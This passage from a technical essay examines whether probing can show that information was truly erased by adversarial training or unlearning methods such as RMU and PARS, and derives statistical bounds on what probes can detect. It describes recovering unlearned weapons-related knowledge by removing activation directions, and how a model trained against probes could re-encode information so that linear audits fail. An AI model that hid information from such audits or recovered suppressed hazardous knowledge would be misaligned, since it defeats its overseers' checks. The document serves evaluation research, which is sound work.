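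In the experiment on sentiment and race, an algorithm had inferred the race labels from the tweets' wording and location. After 50 epochs, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the encoder seemed to have removed information about race. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its vectors, using the same architecture and training tweets. The new classifier reached 56.0% on the same development set. With about 10,000 tweets in that set, the Hoeffding margin is only 1.2 percentage points.

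Both networks had the same family, data and vectors, so only the way they were trained can explain the difference. A likely reason is that the encoder kept changing while the adversary trained, so the adversary's weights were always fitted to a slightly older version of the encoder. The new classifier trained on fixed vectors.

The same happened with the other combinations of task and attribute, where new classifiers recovered age with 57.3% accuracy, gender with 58.5% and race with 63.1%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, recovery of race in the sentiment experiment rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. Elazar and Goldberg tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, gave the adversary more weight in training, and used several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced recovery of race to 54.8%, but no setting prevented leakage completely. Elazar and Goldberg advise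 against trusting the adversary's score and recommend checking it with a separately trained classifier, preferably on unseen data.

### Linear and non-linear classifiers

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, removed information with a method called iterative null-space projection. They train a linear classifier with weight vector w to predict the attribute, then replace every activation vector x with

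$$x'=x-\frac{w\cdot x}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The projection subtracts the part of x that lies along w, so w · x′ is zero for every input and the classifier gives every input the same prediction. Because the projection was designed to make this classifier fail, the failure is not evidence that other classifiers would fail too. A new linear classifier can often still predict the attribute from other directions, so Ravfogel and colleagues repeat the procedure many times.

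The procedure was tested on GloVe word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers. The data consisted of the 7,500 most male-biased and 7,500 most female-biased words, as measured along the direction between "he" and "she", and 7,500 neutral words, with 30% held out for testing. A linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy before the procedure and 49.3% after 35 rounds. After those rounds, a network with one hidden layer could still separate them with 85.0% accuracy.

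The first bracket is the main cause here, because the projections left little for linear classifiers to use, while the vectors still held most of the information in a form that a small network could use. Ravfogel and colleagues had expected this. They define a set of vectors as guarded with respect to a class of classifiers if no classifier in that class beats guessing the majority label, and they claim this only for linear classifiers.

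A footnote in their paper complicates the usual advice to follow a failed linear probe with a non-linear one. A support vector machine with an RBF kernel, which is also non-linear, scored at chance on the same vectors. With enough data and suitable settings, this kind of classifier can approximate practically any boundary between two classes, so it more likely failed because of the sample or the chosen settings than because of a basic limit. If Ravfogel and colleagues had tried only this classifier, the gender information would have seemed to be gone in non-linear form too. *Shielded Representations*, a 2023 successor to their method, computes the projections from the gradients of neural-network probes. This extends the removal beyond linear classifiers but does not settle whether other kinds of classifier could still recover the information.

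### The linear probes on RMU

A more consequential negative result concerns hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a set of four-option questions on biological, cyber and chemical weapons, together with the unlearning method RMU. RMU changes the weights of only three neighbouring layers, training them to push the activations at one layer towards a fixed random vector on hazardous text while keeping them close to the original model's on ordinary text.

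RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open language model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cyber questions, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. To check whether the model still encoded the answers but no longer output them, the researchers trained linear probes on every layer to predict the correct option, using half of the questions for training and the other half for testing. The probes scored only slightly better than chance, and the researchers concluded that RMU does not just hide the information superficially.

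The sample was small for such a conclusion. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) puts the biology set at about 1,270 questions, so each biology probe had about 635 training labels. Zephyr-7B's activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions, enough for a linear probe to fit that many random labels, so the second bracket could be large. With about 635 test questions, the Hoeffding margin is 4.9 percentage points for a single layer and 7.1 points if a researcher picks the best of 32 layers. An accuracy slightly above 25% could therefore be luck or a little real information.

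A probe's result also depends on which layer it reads. According to *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), RMU altered layers 5, 6 and 7 of this model. Earlier layers work as they did before unlearning, so a probe that fails there would also have failed on the original model.

The label is also unusual because it is a letter from A to D whose meaning changes with every question, so the model has to compare the four options before its activations can encode the right letter. If RMU disrupts that comparison, the probe will fail even when the relevant fact is still in the model's weights. *The WMDP Benchmark* itself notes that RMU perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than it unlearns it, because only three layers change.

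Experiments with a different kind of intervention support that reading. *An Adversarial Perspective* removed a single direction from the RMU model's activations and let the model answer the questions as usual. Accuracy on the biology questions rose to 52.5% when the method used Wikipedia text as the harmless reference for finding the direction and did not use the original model. The method did not train on the correct answers, so it could not have taught them to the model and must have restored access to knowledge that RMU had left in place.

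In *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a similar intervention recovered 64% of the gap for RMU and 19% for a variant called ILU-RMU. Removing the direction that made ILU-RMU refuse to answer lowered its refusal rate from 98% to 0% but recovered no knowledge. Someone who had tried only the second intervention could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

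Even so, the later layers may not have contained the right letter in a form that a linear probe could read. The original probes' failure was still weak evidence about the model as a whole, because the model could hold the facts in weights that RMU had not changed.

### The generative probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues applied their generative probes to WMDP by turning the biology questions into open-ended questions and using the correct option as the target answer. At each layer they trained the probe, again a copy of the model's output layer, for up to 50 epochs, stopping if it had not improved for three.

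The table gives the number of questions on each side of the 80/20 split. The WMDP figures assume the split covers all of the roughly 1,270 biology questions. The margins are one-sided Hoeffding margins at 95% confidence for a single layer.

| Benchmark | Model | Training / test questions | Score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | 320 / 80 | Share of answers that entail the right one | 13.7 points |
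| MUSE-News | LLaMA2-7B | 80 / 20 | Share of the right answer's words in the output | 27.4 points |
| WMDP-Bio | Zephyr-7B | 1,016 / 254 | Rating from 1 to 4 by a language model | 0.23 on the scale |

Reisizadeh and colleagues show the layer-by-layer scores only as curves. On TOFU, they report more leakage from hidden layers than from the output for almost all methods. On the MUSE-News questions, the probes scored higher than the models' own outputs only in the final layers. With 20 test questions, small differences between those curves mean little. They mention no separate validation set for early stopping, so the test questions may have influenced when training stopped.

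RMU had the best result on the original multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio because its accuracy was lowest, at 31.2%, compared with 42.5% for negative preference optimization and 41.6% for a simplified version of that method. But it was substantially more vulnerable than those methods to the generative probes. The other methods' ordinary outputs were rated nearly zero, while probes on their hidden layers recovered substantial content. The meaning of "nearly zero" is unclear, because the paper describes a scale that starts at 1.

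The linear and generative probes predict different things. Reisizadeh and colleagues note that a model can fail a multiple-choice test if unlearning only disrupts the ranking of a few options, even though its activations still support a written answer. A graded rating of the generative probe's output may also reward a fluent, relevant answer that lacks the particular fact, whereas the multiple-choice linear probe gets no credit for being on topic. A high score from the generative probe therefore does not show that the linear probe missed the same information.

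Another study makes it less likely that the answer format alone explains the contrast. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) also tested RMU on open-ended generation, by searching for short prompts that make the model produce a given text. Each text's score is its length divided by the length of the shortest prompt found, so a lower score means the text is harder to extract. The median score on WMDP-Bio fell from 2.50 for the original model to 1.25 for RMU, so RMU looked successful on this test. The generative probes differ from this test in that they read hidden layers and train on hundreds of correct answers, and that training makes a control essential.

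### A model that never saw the facts

The "original" model in Reisizadeh and colleagues' paper had trained on both the material to forget and the material to keep. The main text and appendices include no probe results for a model that never trained on the material to forget. Without that control, we cannot tell how much of a probe's score comes from knowledge that survived unlearning.

The probes have enough weights to learn a lot from their own training data. For LLaMA2-7B, with 32,000 word fragments in its vocabulary and 4,096 numbers in each activation vector, a copy of the output layer contains about 131 million weights. It can learn the usual form of an answer and which kinds of name or date are common from the training questions. On TOFU, it may also learn something about an author from a training question that helps it answer a test question, since splitting the questions at random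 would put the same authors in both sets. Splitting by independent facts would avoid this.

A model could also answer the stag-party question correctly without remembering the article. Elton John and David Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005, which newspapers covered widely. The BBC articles in MUSE-News date from after August 2023, but LLaMA2-7B could have learned the year of the partnership during its original training and inferred the year of the party from it. If a probe on a copy that never saw the BBC articles also produced 2005, the example would not be evidence of failed unlearning.

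A control is easy to make for TOFU because its authors are fictitious. A researcher can fine-tune a model only on the authors to be kept and train the same probe on that model. A control for WMDP is harder to make because the original training data contain a great deal of biology. The proper control would be a model pretrained without the hazardous material, which would be expensive.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, show how much difference a control can make. They tested unlearning mainly on image classifiers, using linear probes to distinguish a forgotten class from the classes to be kept. The probes were over 96% accurate on several datasets, but they beat probes on networks retrained from scratch without the forgotten class by at most 15.4 points. On a set of chest X-rays, the probe scored 96.2% after one of the unlearning methods, so the probe on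 the retrained network must have scored at least 80.8%, even though that network had never seen the class. Most of the probe's success on the X-rays therefore reflected how different the forgotten class's images were from the others.

Yu and colleagues also tested the forgetting of individual examples. Their probes scored about 50%, which they describe as indistinguishable from chance. This is also a failed probe, so another classifier might still detect which examples the network had forgotten.

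A theorem in Reisizadeh and colleagues' paper seems at first to make a control unnecessary. It starts from the fact that the output layer's softmax cancels any change that adds the same amount to every word's score. If moving the activation vector in some direction has only that effect, the output reveals nothing about information stored in that direction. The theorem then gives a lower bound on I(S; R), the mutual information between the right answer S and the activations R. It also gives an upper bound on I(S; Z | C), the information that the output Z adds about the answer once the context C, which includes the question, is known.

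These two quantities are not comparable. C already determines S, as in the stag-party question, so I(S; Z | C) is zero even for a model that answers every question correctly. I(S; R) can be high even for a model that never saw the facts. A large difference between the two therefore does not show that a model has hidden knowledge.

### Probes used as training targets

PARS, the unlearning method that Reisizadeh and colleagues propose, looks for model weights θ that minimize, in simplified notation,

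$$F(\theta)+\alpha\,G(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{\ell}P_\ell(\theta)$$

F is an ordinary unlearning loss, G is the loss on the data to keep, and P_ℓ is the log loss of an optimized probe at layer ℓ on the material to forget. The sum covers k chosen layers, and α and β set the balance between the terms. Because of the minus sign, training favors changes to the model that raise the probes' loss.

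For MUSE-News, the PARS model was trained to make linear probes fail at layers 24, 26, 28 and 30. The probe that failed to produce 2005 was at layer 28, one of these layers. The evaluation used a newly trained probe, as Elazar and Goldberg recommend, but it was a linear readout of the same kind as the probes used in training.

Removing the information would raise the probes' loss, but so would increasing any of the three brackets. The model could encode the information in a form that no linear probe can read, make it harder to learn from a limited sample, or cause probe training to get stuck. Suppose a layer stores the year in one bit, y. The model could replace y with an unrelated random bit b and a second bit a that is 1 when y and b differ and 0 otherwise. The lowest loss of a linear probe would then rise from nearly zero to 1 bit, although a and b together still determine the year. PARS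 rewards the model for changes of this kind as well as for erasing the information.

A failed probe is weaker evidence of erasure if the model was trained against probes, because we would then expect the probe to fail whether or not the information is gone. Suppose, for illustration, that a probe fails on 95% of models that have lost the information, and that among models that still have it, the probe fails on 20% of those never trained against probes and 90% of those that were. If erasure and retention are equally likely beforehand, a failed probe raises the probability of erasure to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20) = 83% for a model never trained against probes, but only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90) = 51% for a model that was.

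Tests that PARS did not train against are more informative, and their results are mixed. One test measures how much of the forgotten material reappears within 64 sampled answers. On TOFU, this score was 84.3 for the original model and 73.7 for PARS, the lowest of the methods compared but still close to the original. Some of those answers could be lucky guesses, and again there is no control to show how many. After 75 steps of retraining on forgotten material, the share of correct TOFU answers from PARS rose from 13.0% to 20.4%, the same score as negative preference optimization after the same retraining.

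The paper's summary of its results is more favourable than its tables. It claims perfect forgetting on TOFU, but PARS scored 13.0% on that measure. It also claims an 82.7% reduction in the 64-attempt score, but the score fell from 84.3 to 73.7, a reduction of 12.6%. After retraining on MUSE-News, PARS is said to have reduced verbatim recall by 61% and knowledge recall by 19% compared with SAM, a method designed to resist retraining. The tables show reductions of 35% (26.8 against 41.3) and 10% (45.3 against 50.1).

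One TOFU result that the paper counts as a success may be a sign of suppression. The test measures memorization by the probability the model assigns to the least likely words of a text, on a standardized scale where lower means less memorized. The original model scored −1.8, the other unlearning methods scored between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS scored −104.6. A model that had never seen these texts would probably assign low probability to many of their words, but nothing would make it rate them so far below the rest of its vocabulary.

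## How many samples an upper bound needs

### The training loss as an upper bound

The lower bound on V-information came from test examples that the probe had never seen. The training examples are the ones that give an upper bound. Let f* be the best predictor in V, whose expected loss equals the conditional V-entropy. Nobody knows which predictor this is, but the population determines it before anyone draws a sample. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to f* as it does to any fixed predictor, and its mean loss on n training examples is unlikely to be much higher than its expected loss. Let m_n be the empirical minimum, the lowest training loss of any member of V. It can't be higher than the training loss of f*. With probability at least 1 − δ,

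$$m_n\;\le\;\hat L(f^*)\;\le\;H_V(Y\mid X)+R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where R is again the width of the interval that contains every loss. Rearranging this and subtracting from the baseline gives

$$I_V(X\to Y)\;\le\;H_V(Y\mid\varnothing)-m_n+R\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If no member of V reaches the infimum, the same argument works with members that come arbitrarily close to it.

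This derivation doesn't depend on the size of V. If the family is very flexible, some member will fit the training labels almost perfectly, so m_n will be near zero and the bound will be useless, but still valid.

For the linear probes in the toy table, where the label is the exclusive-or of two bits, the bound is valid but loose. Their conditional V-entropy is 1 bit. A sample of eight examples has a 38% chance of missing at least one of the four combinations, and the empirical minimum is then 0 because a linear probe can fit any three combinations arbitrarily closely. In the remaining samples the minimum is at most 1 bit, so its average over all samples is at most 0.62 bits, well below the true value.

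A badly fitted baseline could push a lower bound above the true value, but it only loosens an upper bound. With a yes-or-no label, 1 bit is always a safe baseline for the upper bound if the probe family can predict a probability of 1/2 without input.

Poor training, however, does invalidate the bound. In the same toy problem, the best network with two hidden units has a loss of 0.152 bits. If both units are dead, training ends at a loss of 1 bit regardless of the number of examples. With a million examples the margin is 3.170 × √(ln 20 / 2,000,000) = 0.004 bits, so a researcher who mistook the final training loss for m_n would conclude that the family extracts at most 0.004 bits, when it actually extracts 0.848. The researcher needs a proof that training reached the empirical minimum, or at least a number that provably lies below that minimum.

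Researchers often penalize large weights or stop training early because the probe then does better on new examples, which tightens the lower bound. Both habits leave the training loss above the empirical minimum of the full probe family, and it is easy to mistake this loss for the minimum that the upper bound requires. A researcher who wants both bounds may have to train twice, once for the best test loss and once for the lowest training loss. Many papers report only the test loss.

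### The same argument in operations research

The argument predates probing and appears in *Monte Carlo bounding techniques for determining solution quality in stochastic programs* (Mak, Morton and Wood, 1999), which applies it to planning under uncertainty. In a stochastic program, a planner chooses a decision that minimizes expected cost, such as where to station trucks before knowing the day's orders. The planner usually can't compute the expected cost, so they draw n random scenarios and find the decision with the lowest average cost over them. In probing, predictors in V correspond to decisions, log loss to cost, and the conditional V-entropy to the true minimum expected cost.

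Mak and colleagues' first theorem proves that the expected value of the sample optimum is at most the true optimum. It requires the expected cost of each decision to exist and almost nothing else. The cost need not be convex or smooth, and some decisions may be restricted to whole numbers. They attribute the direction of the error to inside information, since someone who optimizes over a few known scenarios does better on them than anyone could do on all possible scenarios.

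A second theorem shows that the bound improves, on average, as n grows. Leaving out each of n + 1 examples in turn gives n + 1 samples of size n. Any predictor's loss on the full sample is the average of its losses on these smaller samples. Its loss on each smaller sample is at least the minimum for that sample, so the minimum loss on the full sample is at least the average of those minima.

Mak and colleagues used the first theorem to build a confidence interval by drawing many independent batches, solving each exactly, and averaging the optimal values. Their experiments used 30 batches, mostly of 25 scenarios each. This method uses the central limit theorem instead of Hoeffding's inequality, so the loss must have finite variance but doesn't need a fixed range, and the confidence level is only approximate.

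For a probe, one large sample is better than many batches. Thomas Cover showed that a linear probe can almost always separate random labels perfectly when there are fewer than about twice as many examples as dimensions. If a researcher splits 200,000 examples of a 4,096-dimensional layer into 30 batches, each batch has about 6,667 examples, which is less than twice the number of dimensions (8,192). Every batch would then have an empirical minimum near zero even if the labels were pure noise, and the bound would be useless.

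Their other construction is more useful for a failed probe. It takes the mean loss of a finished probe f̂ on a fresh sample and subtracts the empirical minimum on the same sample. The expected difference is at least the excess loss of f̂. Because both numbers come from the same examples, the sampling noise largely cancels, and Mak and colleagues found much less variance this way on their four test problems. If the difference is small, the probe was close to the best in its family, but a large difference is inconclusive, since the empirical minimum may be low only because V is flexible.

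### A linear probe on 4,096 dimensions

To see how loose the bound is for a realistic layer, suppose the activations have 4,096 dimensions and the labels are fair coin flips, so no probe can extract any information about them. The baseline is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. Let V be the linear probes with their output probabilities clipped to between 0.01 and 0.99. Their losses lie between 0.010 and 4.605 nats, so R is about 4.6.

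With 4,000 examples the activation vectors will generally be linearly independent, so there are weights that give each example any score we like, whatever its label. The empirical minimum is 0.010 nats. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.693 − 0.010 + 0.089 = 0.772 nats, which exceeds the label's entropy and so rules nothing out.

When n is many times larger than the number of dimensions d, Wilks's theorem implies that each weight that fits only noise lowers the total training loss by about half a nat on average. The mean loss therefore falls by about d/(2n). The table adds the Hoeffding margin at 95% confidence.

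| Training examples | Loss reduction from fitting noise (nats) | Margin (nats) | Upper bound on V-information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.683 | 0.089 | 0.693 (no constraint) |
| 100,000 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.038 |
| 200,000 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

If a probe always gives one of the labels a probability of about 61% and is right 61% of the time, it extracts 0.023 nats. So even with 200,000 examples of pure noise, the bound can't rule out a modest but usable signal. Covering 32 layers at once means replacing δ = 0.05 with 0.05/32, which raises the bound from 0.023 to 0.029 nats.

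The linear probes in *The WMDP Benchmark* had about 635 training questions per layer for biology, with the same 4,096 dimensions and four labels. The bound would have been the full 2 bits, whatever the probes' test accuracy. A linear probe for four labels has about three times as many free weights as one for two labels, so with 200,000 questions, fitting noise would still account for about 0.03 nats before the margin. The benchmark has less than 1/150 of that number of questions on biology.

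### Limiting the weights instead of counting dimensions

A family's flexibility can be measured in ways other than counting its dimensions. *Non-asymptotic confidence bounds for the optimal value of a stochastic program* (2016) points out that the sample optimum approximates the true optimal value much better than the sample's best decision approximates the true best decision, and that the accuracy of the sample optimum is almost independent of the dimension. This seems to contradict the table, where the bound depends on d.

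The difference lies in what limits V. Suppose every activation vector, extended by a constant 1 for the bias, has length at most C, and V contains only linear probes whose weight vector has length at most B. Choose B so that BC = 4.6. No score can then go beyond ±4.6, which keeps every probability between 0.01 and 0.99 without any capping. With coin-flip labels, the best weights are zero, with a loss of ln 2. The log loss is convex, so it lies above its tangent at that point:

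$$\hat L(w)\;\ge\;\ln 2-B\,\big\lVert\nabla\hat L(0)\big\rVert$$

The gradient is an average of n independent vectors, each of length at most C/2 and pointing in a random direction or its opposite. Its expected length is therefore at most C/(2√n), so fitting noise can lower the loss by at most BC/(2√n) on average, regardless of the number of dimensions.

At n = 4,000, this is 4.6/(2 × 63.2) = 0.036 nats. Adding the margin of 0.089 gives an upper bound of about 0.125 nats. The same number of examples gave no bound for the capped family.

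Limiting the size of a probe's weights weakens the claim. Suppose the label shifts the activation vector along one direction by 1% of C, one way or the other. An unrestricted linear probe can put a very large weight on that direction and extract the full bit. A probe limited to BC = 4.6 can produce scores of only ±0.046, which provide 0.023 nats of information. An unlearning method that shrank the signal without removing it would therefore pass a test against the restricted probes, but an attacker could still recover the label by using larger weights.

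### Xu and colleagues' two-sided theorem

The one-sided bound holds whatever V is, but it gives no advance notice of how loose it will be. Xu and colleagues answer that with a theorem on how far the empirical V-information can be from the truth in either direction. Their estimate Î_V is the lowest average loss on the sample without activations, minus the lowest average loss with them. If the logarithm of every probability that V can output lies between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ

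$$\big|I_V(X\to Y)-\hat I_V(X\to Y)\big|\;\le\;4\,\mathfrak R_N(\mathcal G_V)+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

N is the number of examples. B here is a limit on log-probabilities, not on weights. The set 𝒢_V contains one function for each predictor f in V, which maps an example (x, y) to log f[x](y). ℜ_N is the Rademacher complexity:

$$\mathfrak R_N(\mathcal G)=\mathbb E\left[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma_i\,g(x_i,y_i)\right|\right]$$

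Each σ_i is a coin flip worth +1 or −1. A fixed function can't match coin flips on average, but the best function in a large set, chosen after the flips, may match them well. A high complexity means V can fit noise in a sample of this size. Xu and colleagues note that the complexity typically falls in proportion to 1/√N.

The proof bounds the largest gap between training loss and expected loss over all members of V, but an upper bound on V-information only requires bounding the gap for f*. The complexity term lets a researcher calculate, before collecting data, how far the estimate can be from the true value. The second term alone is about four times the Hoeffding margin for the capped probes above.

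Xu and colleagues work out one case in full, in which the probe predicts a numerical label. V contains the predictors that output a normal distribution with mean Wx + b and variance 1, or with a constant mean c when there is no input. The matrix (W, b) has norm at most 1, activation vectors have length at most k_x, and labels have length at most k_y. With M = (k_x + k_y)² + ln 2π, their corollary gives

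$$\big|I_V(X\to Y)-\hat I_V(X\to Y)\big|\;\le\;\frac{M}{\sqrt{4N}}\left(1+4\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\right)$$

For k_x = k_y = 1 and δ = 0.05, M is 5.84 and the bracket is 10.79, so the margin is 31.5/√N nats at 90% confidence. The printed corollary seems to have dropped a factor of 4. The proof bounds the Rademacher complexity by M/√(4N), and the theorem multiplies the complexity by 4, so the bracket should begin with 4 instead of 1, which makes the margin 40.3/√N nats.

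With this family, the V-information is half the variance that the probe explains. A label between −1 and 1 has a variance of at most 1, so the V-information can't exceed 0.5 nats. The corrected margin falls below 0.5 nats only when N exceeds about 6,500, so with fewer examples the corollary can't rule out any possible value of the V-information.

The margin grows with the square of the activation norm once k_x is large. If each of 4,096 coordinates is typically about 1 in size, the activation vector has a norm of about 64.

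| Longest activation vector, k_x | Margin × √N, as printed | Margin × √N, following the proof | Examples for a margin of 0.1 nats, following the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5 | 40.3 | 162,000 |
| 10 | 663 | 847 | 72 million |
| 64 | 22,800 | 29,100 | 85 billion |

Dividing the activations by 64 would return the margin to its value in the first row, but it would also change the family of probes. A weight norm of at most 1 on the rescaled activations corresponds to a norm of at most 1/64 on the original ones, so the probe could detect only strong signals.

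Like the one-sided bound, the theorem requires the exact minimum of the empirical loss. Gradient descent can get close to it for a linear probe, whose loss is convex. But if a neural network's training ends γ nats above the minimum, the estimate of V-information is γ nats too low, and more samples won't reduce this error.

### Measuring the best predictor without finding it

Kong and Valiant (2019), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, showed that a number of labelled examples proportional to √d is enough to estimate how well the best linear predictor in d dimensions would do, even though finding that predictor takes a number proportional to d. The table for 4,096 dimensions is therefore too pessimistic in suggesting that an upper bound on what an unrestricted linear probe can extract requires far more examples than dimensions.

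The measure of success is explained variance. Let x be the activation vector and y a numerical label with mean 0 and variance 1, such as +1 or −1 for a balanced yes-or-no label. Suppose the activations are white, meaning every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. The linear predictor β · x with the smallest expected squared error has β = 𝔼[yx], and it explains a fraction ‖β‖² of the label's variance.

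The obvious estimate of ‖β‖² averages y_i x_i over the sample and takes the squared length of the result. This fails badly when n is small:

$$\Big\lVert\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i\Big\rVert^2=\frac1{n^2}\sum_i y_i^2\lVert x_i\rVert^2+\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i<j}y_i y_j\,(x_i\cdot x_j)$$

For a label of ±1, the first sum averages d/n, whatever the relation between x and y. With 4,096 dimensions and 4,000 examples, d/n is 1.02, so by this estimate pure noise would appear to explain the entire label.

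Kong and Valiant drop the first sum, in which each example is paired with itself, and average over the pairs of different examples. For two independent examples, the expectation of the product is the product of the expectations:

$$\mathbb E\big[y_1y_2\,(x_1\cdot x_2)\big]=\mathbb E[y_1x_1]\cdot\mathbb E[y_2x_2]=\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

The average over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs is therefore an unbiased estimate at any sample size. Roughly, it measures whether activations point in similar directions more often for examples with the same label than for examples with different labels. The estimate of each coordinate of β is still too noisy to use, but the average combines thousands of coordinates into one number, and much of their noise cancels.

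For coin-flip labels, each pair contributes a value with mean 0 and variance d, and different pairs are uncorrelated even when they share an example. The standard error is therefore √(2d/(n(n − 1))), or about √(2d)/n.

| Labelled examples | Standard error of explained variance, d = 4,096 |
|---|---|
| 64 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 |
| 4,000 | 0.023 |

The first row shows that the constant in front of √d matters a great deal. The square root of 4,096 is 64, but 64 examples are useless. With 4,000 examples, an estimate of zero would give an upper limit of about 0.04 on the explained variance at 95% confidence, using a normal approximation. A probe fitted to the same data could match any labels.

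Kong and Valiant also prove that any method needs at least a constant times √d examples, even to distinguish pure noise from a label that is almost exactly linear in x. Their upper bound on the number of examples needed holds for any relation between x and y, linear or not, provided the fourth moments are bounded. That condition excludes distributions in which rare, extreme activations dominate the average.

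Xu and colleagues show that explained variance equals V-information in nats when V contains the predictors that output a normal distribution with variance 1/2 and a linear mean. The connection is weaker for linear classifiers with log loss. If the explained variance is exactly zero and the labels are balanced, these classifiers extract no information either, because the loss is convex and its gradient at zero weights is zero. But a small explained variance doesn't guarantee that they extract little information. Suppose the label always matches the sign of one coordinate, which has size 0.05 in 99% of examples and about 10 in the rest. The best linear predictor has to fit the rare large values and explains only 2.2% of the variance, yet a linear classifier with a large weight on that coordinate is always right.

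Kong and Valiant estimate the error of the best linear classifier for yes-or-no labels, but under much stronger assumptions. The activations must follow a normal distribution, and the probability of the label must be a logistic function of a linear score. They describe the restrictions to this model and to balanced classes as limitations of their method.

### Whitening and the directions with little variance

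Real activations are not white, but we can whiten them by subtracting the mean and multiplying by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. Whitening doesn't change how much variance the best linear predictor explains, because any linear function of the old vectors is a linear function of the new ones.

Estimating Σ requires activations but no labels, so a researcher can collect the data by running the model on more text. Kong and Valiant put the number of activation vectors needed at a multiple of d/ε² for well-behaved distributions, where ε is the relative error in Σ, which adds an error of order ε to the result. For 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.05, that is a multiple of about 1.6 million. Collecting these vectors is much less work than writing and checking as many labelled questions.

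The text should come from the same population as the labelled examples. Kong and Valiant suggest that a general collection such as Wikipedia could stand in. This is sensible for predicting ordinary outcomes but risky for claiming that information is absent, because a direction that hardly varies over Wikipedia may vary a lot over questions about the forgotten subject, or vice versa.

Without whitening, Kong and Valiant instead assume that the label is linear with independent noise, and that the length of β and the largest variance in any direction are bounded. They can then still estimate the unexplained variance to within about ε from a multiple of d^(1−√ε) examples. The pairwise trick now gives βᵀΣ²β rather than the explained variance, βᵀΣβ, and chains of three or more examples give βᵀΣ³β and so on. A weighted sum of these terms approximates βᵀΣβ, just as a polynomial without a linear term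 can approximate a straight line over a limited range. The approximation is worst for directions with very small variance.

Without either kind of assumption, there is a constant c for which provably no method can use c × d examples to reliably distinguish labels that are an exact linear function of x from labels that are pure noise. The signal can lie in directions whose variance is so small that it has no detectable effect on the pairwise products.

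Their wine experiment used 150,000 reviews to predict a wine's score from its tasting note. The largest set of features had 10,000 dimensions and explained about 53% of the variance. They partly whitened the features using the whole unlabelled collection, removed the 5% or 10% of dimensions with the smallest variance, and obtained promising estimates from fewer labelled reviews than dimensions. Removing those dimensions is harmless if the aim is to find out whether more data would help, but in an audit of unlearning it would discard the dimensions where a weakened signal is most likely to remain.

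The same method works for some nonlinear probes if we add features. In the toy problem, with the two bits recoded as ±1, the label is uncorrelated with each bit, so the expected estimate is zero. Adding the product of the bits as a third coordinate raises the expected estimate to one. In a 4,096-dimensional layer, adding the product of every pair of coordinates creates about 8.4 million more features. The standard error for noise labels is then about 4,096/n, or 0.04 with 100,000 labelled examples, whereas a fitted probe could match any labels until n reached the millions. But whitening the features would require many millions of activation vectors and a covariance matrix with about 70 trillion entries.

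### Families of yes-or-no predictors

Kong and Valiant's method relies on the geometry of linear functions and squared error. For an arbitrary family of yes-or-no predictors, the most general results so far are in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, July 2026). The paper starts from a reference distribution and a family F of yes-or-no functions, called distinguishers. Given samples from an unknown distribution P, the tester must accept if P is the reference distribution, and reject if some function in F outputs "yes" with a probability that differs by more than ε between P and the reference distribution. In the paper's example, which uses medical records, the question is whether patients with a disease look like the general population or whether some small decision tree picks out a subgroup that is overrepresented among them.

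To apply this to probes, let each sample be a pair of an activation vector and a label. In the reference distribution, the activations have the same distribution, but the labels are fair coin flips. For each classifier f in the family, the distinguisher outputs "yes" when f gets the label wrong. Under the reference distribution, it outputs "yes" with probability exactly 1/2, so the tester must reject whenever some classifier has an error rate more than ε away from 1/2. Bun and colleagues use the same construction elsewhere in the paper.

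Nobody has an explicit formula for the distribution of a model's activations, but the paper also covers the case where both distributions are known only through samples. A researcher can produce reference samples by pairing fresh activation vectors with coin flips.

Acceptance is evidence of absence, because the tester would have rejected with probability at least 1 − δ if any classifier in the family beat chance by more than ε. But the guarantee that it accepts covers only labels that are pure noise. If the best classifier beats chance by some amount less than ε, the tester may accept or reject.

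An upper bound on accuracy also limits the information that capped probes can extract. Suppose the labels y are balanced and coded as ±1, and a linear probe's score s is capped at ±S. The log loss is at least ln 2 − ys/2, so the probe extracts at most half the average of ys, in nats. Up to a constant, the capped score is an average over thresholds of whether s exceeds each threshold, and each of these comparisons is a linear classifier. If no such classifier has an error rate below 1/2 − ε, the average of ys is at most 2Sε, and the probes extract at most Sε nats. For S = 4.6 and ε = 0.05, that is 0.23 nats.

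A constant multiple of d/ε² samples is enough for the tester, whatever the distribution, because the empirical error rates of all the classifiers in the family are then close to their true error rates. Here d is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers with a bias, d is one more than the number of activation dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.05, d/ε² is about 1.6 million.

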